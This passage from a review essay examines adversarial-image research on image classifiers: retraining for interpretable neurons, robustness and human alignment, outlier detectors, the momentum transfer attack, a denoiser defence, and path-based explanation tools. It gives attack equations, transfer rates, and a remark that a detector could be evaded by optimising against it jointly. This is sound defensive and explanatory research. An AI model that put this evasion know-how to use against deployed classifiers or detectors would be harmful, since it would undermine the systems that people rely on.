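They also made new adversarial images for each network, including the retrained ones, which removed the main weakness of the 2017 tests. The results were less impressive. Their consistency score, which uses the same formula as LC, hardly changed on ordinary images (in VGG-16, for example, it fell from 0.0296 to 0.0287). On adversarial images it rose from 0.0133 to 0.0206 in ResNet-18 and from 0.0187 to 0.0220 in VGG-16, but only from 0.0116 to 0.0121 in AlexNet.

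The new version also includes Bau and colleagues' test, which matches neurons with labelled concepts in the Broden images. These are the percentages of neurons that matched an object or a texture, before and after retraining:

| Network | Objects, real images | Objects, under attack | Textures, real images | Textures, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17.2 → 16.4 | 10.2 → 11.3 | 13.3 → 20.7 | 12.1 → 18.8 |
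| VGG-16 | 34.6 → 30.9 | 6.4 → 17.4 | 11.9 → 18.0 | 2.9 → 14.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 33.8 → 33.8 | 6.1 → 6.8 | 12.7 → 21.3 | 4.3 → 15.0 |

The attack eliminated most of the object detectors in the original VGG-16 and ResNet-18, which supports the 2017 finding. Retraining restored many of them in VGG-16 but almost none in ResNet-18. On real images, the gain was mainly in texture detectors, and no network had more object detectors than before. If the aim was to produce neurons that represent objects, only the VGG-16 result under attack is encouraging. Matching neurons to concepts is also a limited test. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that it doesn't show whether the network uses a neuron for the concept it matches.

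The cost was higher too. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.6 points in VGG-16, 10.7 in AlexNet and 12.3 in ResNet-18.

### Are robust networks more human-like?

The group hypothesized that a network which resists adversarial images will have features that people can understand. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found support for this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They computed which pixels most affect a network's error. For ordinary networks the result looks like noise, while for adversarially trained ones it follows edges and other visible features of the object. When they allowed much larger adversarial changes, the images made for robust networks came to look like the target class. They describe the pixel experiments as only exploratory.

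Tsipras and colleagues also offer an explanation for the loss of accuracy. Suppose one feature agrees with the correct label 95% of the time, and many others are each only weakly related to it. A classifier that averages all the weak features can be right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each of them slightly can reverse the average. They prove that in this setting any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is at most 19% accurate under attack, while one that relies on the single strong feature is 95% accurate in both cases. If real images are similar, then the Tsinghua group lost some accuracy because its networks relied less on fragile features, and better training wouldn't recover it.

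*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), however, reports that the match between these pixel maps and human perception peaks at an intermediate level of robustness and then declines. But *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) finds that robust networks are more alike than standard networks in the image changes they are sensitive to, and that people can interpret those changes more easily.

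The evidence from single neurons is less favourable and agrees with the 2019 Broden results. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared standard and robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. In the robust versions, neurons often switched from detecting objects to detecting textures and colours, and responded to fewer types of input. Yet the robust networks as a whole relied more on shape, as people do. When shown pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, they classified by outline about 67% of the time, compared with 25% for standard networks.

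Recent research studies the 2019 idea of ambiguity using superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features overlap. A neuron then responds to several unrelated things, and an attacker can exploit the overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial training reduces the overlap in small artificial networks. Their evidence for ResNet-18 was only indirect. A second network, using a few features at a time, could reconstruct the activations of robust versions more accurately than those of non-robust versions. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, built artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and found that adversarial training discarded exactly the weak ones. Elimadi leaves open whether the same process makes real networks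 easier to interpret.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training reduced the number of features when the task was hard or the network small, and increased it when the task was easy and the network large. In ResNet-18, trained on small images in ten classes, early layers lost up to half their features while the deepest ones gained up to four times as many. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis, whose networks were trained on ImageNet, a much harder task. But it does mean that less overlap can't be the general reason robust networks look more interpretable.

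Direct comparisons with people are also discouraging. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that human-like representations and robustness don't always go together. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Two of the four classifiers came from ARES, a benchmark by Dong, Su, Zhu and others. Each of the four agreed with people about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%). The average had to be about 50%, because each person's choice could match only one classifier in the pair, but a single classifier could have scored well above that.

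The results for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative because these classifiers played no part in making the images. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust classifiers were closer to people.

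## From explaining errors to attacking and defending networks

In August 2017 Dong and colleagues used adversarial images to study neurons. Over the next year or so, they and other Tsinghua researchers produced a contest-winning attack, a contest-winning defence, a new way of detecting attacks and a visual tool for working out why attacks succeed. Citations and author lists suggest that some of this work grew out of the interpretability research, but they don't show that for the rest.

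### Detecting adversarial images as outliers

The August paper already contains a detector. Dong and colleagues reasoned that although an attack pulls an image's representation towards the target class, the result would still look unusual among real images of that class. To test this, they fitted a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the representations of the training images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The distribution for class $i$ has a mean $\mu_i$ and a matrix $\Sigma_i$ that describes how the activations vary together. For a new image $x$, the network first predicts a class $\hat{y}$, and the detector then computes

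$$\log \mathcal{N}\big(\phi(x);\, \mu_{\hat{y}}, \Sigma_{\hat{y}}\big)$$

A low value suggests an attack. If the network labels a cat as a school bus, for example, the detector compares the cat's representation with those of real school buses.

The group reports an AUC of 0.817 for AlexNet, 0.847 for VGG-16 and 0.926 for ResNet-18. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more unusual than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

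Dong and colleagues' claim that this procedure reveals when a network makes mistakes is too broad. The networks misclassified many of the real images without any attack (almost a third for VGG-16), and flagging one of those counted as a false alarm in the test. The attacks also targeted the classes to which the networks gave the lowest probability, which probably made the attacks easier to spot.

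The first version of the momentum paper, from October 2017, cites the detector as evidence that detection is feasible. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) are less optimistic about detectors in general. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, they write that detection works as long as the attacker doesn't know about the detector or the attack is weak. Otherwise the attacker can look for an image that fools both the network and the detector. They didn't test the August detector, but it looks easy to fool this way because its score changes smoothly with the activations. An attacker could add the score to the formula for the joint attack and optimise everything at once.

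### The momentum attack

Google Brain organised a contest on adversarial images for NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. Entrants submitted attacks or defences as programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret images. Attackers couldn't see or query the defences, so they needed images that would fool unfamiliar networks.

Existing attacks were poor at fooling networks other than the one they were computed on. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient only once, at the original image, and this gradient becomes a bad guide as the image changes. Taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time almost always fools the attacked network, but the resulting images transfer less well to others. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data.

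Their remedy was momentum, a standard technique for training networks. The attack keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and follows the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Dividing each gradient by its overall size keeps one large gradient from dominating the total. The number $\mu$ controls how quickly old gradients fade. The best value was about 1, at which they don't fade.

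Suppose the normalised gradients for one pixel over four steps are 3, −1, 2 and −1, in arbitrary units. Without momentum, the pixel moves up, down, up and down, and ends where it started. With $\mu = 1$, the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so the pixel moves up at every step.

The table shows how often non-targeted attacks on Inception v3 fooled that network and three others. The researchers used 1,000 images and changed each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255.

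| Attack | Inception v3 (attacked) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Ten steps | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Momentum more than doubled the transfer rate of the ten-step attack. Dong and colleagues' main explanation is that a steadier direction carries the image past small regions where only the attacked network makes a mistake. They found that successive changes were indeed more alike with momentum. But they also mention a simpler explanation: steadier steps may cancel out less and so change the image more in total, as in the example with one pixel. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

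The second technique was to attack several networks at once. The group averaged the networks' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, and computed a single loss from the average, rather than adding up the networks' losses as in August. To compare ways of combining the networks, they attacked three and tested on a fourth. When Inception v3 was the fourth, the momentum attack fooled it 87.9% of the time with averaged logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with combined losses. Without momentum, the attack with averaged logits fooled it 72.1% of the time, so momentum contributed more than the choice between logits, probabilities and losses.

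Networks with adversarial training held up better. The group tested three that were trained on adversarial images made against other networks as well as themselves, which was the strongest defence the group knew of for ImageNet. Each was held out in turn, and images made by attacking six other networks together fooled it 23.3% to 40.3% of the time. That is a serious failure rate for a defence, although the six always included the other two adversarially trained networks, so the attacker could practise on networks similar to the target.

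The Tsinghua team, TsAIL, won both attack tracks. Kurakin and colleagues report that its non-targeted attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for the one-step baseline. But its lowest success rate against any defence was 13.6%, while the runner-up's was 34.1%.

TsAIL's targeted attack won with 40.2%. The team saw no transfer in targeted attacks, so it attacked several commonly used networks directly, presumably hoping that other entrants had built their defences on them. This lack of transfer is a reason to doubt how general the August study's images were, since they were all targeted. Dong and colleagues had relied on earlier work for the claim that images that fool three networks are likely to fool others. The contest doesn't refute that claim, because the August attack had no fixed limit on the change to each pixel.

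Su's part in this work is hard to establish. Kurakin and colleagues list six team members, including Dong and Zhu but not Su. He is an author only on the later version of the momentum paper, for CVPR 2018, and not on the first. The CVPR version cites the August paper once, in a list of defences. Both papers credit the idea of attacking several networks to the same earlier work, by Liu, Chen, Liu and Song. The attack and the August study share authors and a technique, but the documents don't show that the findings about neurons led to the attack.

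### The winning defence

TsAIL also won the defence track, with a network that tries to remove the adversarial change from an image before a classifier sees it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained such a denoiser in the obvious way, to make the pixels of the cleaned image $\hat{x}$ match those of the original $x$. It removed much of the noise, but the classifier amplified the remainder from layer to layer and often still gave the wrong answer. They therefore trained the denoiser to match what the classifier computes from the two images:

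$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

Here $f_l$ is the output of layer $l$, either the last convolutional layer or the logits. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy with different defences. The attacks changed pixels by up to 16 levels.

| Defence | Ordinary images | Attacks using Inception v3 | Attacks using Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Denoiser matching pixels | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
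| Adversarial training with several networks | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Denoiser matching the last convolutional layer | 76.1% | 67.4% | 71.8% |
| Denoiser matching logits | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |

The images from the last denoiser differ more from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial images do. Liao and colleagues conclude that the denoiser removes part of the attack and adds other changes that help the classifier.

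This loss closely resembles the consistent loss from August, especially when $l$ is the last convolutional layer. But training with the consistent loss changes the classifier, while the denoiser adjusts the image without changing the classifier. Dong and Zhu worked on both papers, so an influence is plausible. However, Su isn't an author of the denoiser paper, and its reference list doesn't include the August study. Liao and colleagues trace their loss to earlier work on generating images, where it was called perceptual loss or feature matching. The August paper also uses the term "feature matching", so both groups may have adopted a known technique.

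The evidence for the denoiser has the same gap as the August evidence for retraining. Liao and colleagues call the attacks on Inception v3 "white-box", meaning that the attacker knows the network, but they concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be more accurate because the attacks did not take the denoiser into account. In the contest, the defence classified 95.3% of images correctly on average but only 11.8% under the most effective attack. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th. The contest ranked entries by average accuracy, although a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best.

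### Critical data routing paths

The most direct continuation of the August study is *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, by Wang, Su and colleagues. They cite the August detector and try to outperform it. They look for the channels across the whole network, rather than in one layer, that are enough to produce its answer for a given image.

They attach a gate to every channel, a number $\lambda \geq 0$ that multiplies the channel's output. All gates start at 1, which leaves the network unchanged. For each image, 30 steps of optimisation then adjust the gates (but not the network's weights) to minimise

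$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(x;\Lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_k \|\lambda_k\|_1$$

The first term is small when the gated network gives nearly the same probabilities as the full one. The second, with $\gamma = 0.05$, pushes gates towards zero. Among the gate values that leave the network's top prediction unchanged, the method keeps those with the lowest loss. It doesn't use the correct label, so it can examine wrong predictions as well as right ones.

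In VGG-16, an average of 13.5% of the channels survived. Two simpler methods, which removed the channels with the smallest weights or activations until the answer changed, kept about 89%. Switching off the most important 1% of the surviving channels, or 0.13% of all channels, cut the full network's accuracy by about 34%.

Some evidence also suggests that the paths make sense to people. Wang and colleagues sorted images of the same class into groups, once by their paths and once by their activations in a late layer, and asked online workers which groups looked more consistent. The workers chose the groups based on paths 52% of the time and those based on activations 22% of the time, and saw no difference the rest of the time.

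An adversarial image's path through the early layers resembles that of the original image, but in later layers it diverges and comes to resemble the paths of the target class. The researchers saw this change clearly when they altered an image of a tabby cat so that the network classified it as a car wheel, but could hardly see it when the target was a tiger cat, because the network uses much the same channels for both cat classes.

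To detect attacks, Wang and colleagues put each image's gate values into one list, about 4,000 numbers for VGG-16, and trained standard classifiers to separate real images from adversarial ones. The AUC ranged from 0.879 to 0.919, depending on the classifier and on whether it had 1, 5 or 10 training images per class. They claim a large improvement over the August detector, which achieved 0.847 on VGG-16.

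The two results aren't directly comparable, because the August detector learned only from real images, while the new one also trained on adversarial images from the same attack that it later faced. The test images were different too. Wang and colleagues also left out non-targeted attacks, which an attacker who only wants a wrong answer could use. They did so because these attacks usually end in a similar class, where the paths are hard to tell apart.

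Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) confirmed this weakness in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*. They found that detectors based on Wang and colleagues' paths did much worse on non-targeted attacks than Qiu and colleagues' own detectors, and that a simple version generalised poorly to attacks missing from its training data. The paths were also slow to compute, taking 106 seconds per image for AlexNet and 406 for ResNet-50. Qiu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which traces the connections that contribute most to the answer and took 1.4 and 68 seconds, but Wang and colleagues' method is slow because it has to optimise the gates again for every image.

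Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection about what the paths mean in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*. A small set of neurons can reproduce a network's answer without being the set that the network relied on. Removing an active neuron changes the inputs to the next layer, which can switch on neurons that were inactive for that image. The reduced network may then reach the same answer by a new route. They demonstrated this with an algorithm that deliberately seeks such routes. About 69% of the neurons it ranked in the top tenth had been inactive in the original network.

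Wang and colleagues' method did much better, with about 8%. Khakzar and colleagues found that its paths still roughly contained the critical neurons, but only if all gates start at 1. With random starting values, the paths drifted much further from the neurons that were originally active. Wang and colleagues had correctly started the gates at 1, but did not discuss why this mattered. Their published paths are therefore probably reasonable, though showing that a path suffices for an answer does not show that it explains the answer.

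### Explaining why an attack worked

The contest winners found it slow and inconvenient to explain why a network had made a particular error, according to *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018). They wanted such explanations to design better attacks and defences. Liu and colleagues, who include Su and Zhu, built a visual tool called AEVis with two of the team's members. This reversed the August approach, since the attackers now wanted to study neurons to improve their attacks. The paper cites the momentum attack but not the August study.

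Like Wang and colleagues' method, AEVis looks for the smallest set of channels that preserves a prediction, but it can also do this for a set of images. To save time, it works layer by layer and estimates each channel's contribution by multiplying the channel's activations by the gradient of the prediction. An inactive channel therefore has an estimated contribution of zero, which avoids the problem that Khakzar and colleagues later raised.

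Liu and colleagues also show why listing the most active neurons, as the team had been doing, isn't enough. In a photograph of a sheepdog with a ball, the most active neuron responds to balls, which have little to do with the network's answer. AEVis instead picks out neurons for the dog's ears and head, along with one for white stripes with dark edges. The last one puzzled the researchers until they noticed the white strip between a sheepdog's eyes.

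In the main case study, ResNet-101 labels an adversarial picture of a panda as a guenon monkey. A team member compared 11 ordinary panda pictures with their adversarial versions. The network's activations were almost identical in the early layers and then diverged sharply at one layer. The channel that differed most at that layer normally responds to black patches that look like a panda's ear, but it had stopped responding in the adversarial versions. A channel for panda faces in the next layer had also stopped responding.

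That explains why the network didn't label the picture "panda", but not why it chose "monkey". Comparing the picture with real monkeys, the team member found a channel for monkey faces that responded strongly to the top right corner. That corner contained no monkey, only a dark strip between two bright ones, a pattern also found on a guenon's face. This fits the August claim that neurons respond to informative patches rather than whole objects.

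The same adversarial image also fooled VGG-16, but VGG-16 called it a beagle. A channel that responds to a beagle's black nose had responded to the panda's black ear. So an adversarial image can transfer between two networks and still cause different mistakes for different reasons.

Liu and colleagues describe these findings as root causes, which goes a little too far, because they only compared activations and judged by eye what each channel responds to. A stronger test would have been to restore the ear channel's normal activation and see whether the answer changed back to "panda", much as the video study had corrected captions by raising the activations of chosen neurons.

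Dong and colleagues had hoped the momentum attack would become a benchmark for testing networks and defences. Liu and colleagues used it to make the adversarial images for both networks. Dong, Su and Zhu later worked on the ARES benchmark.
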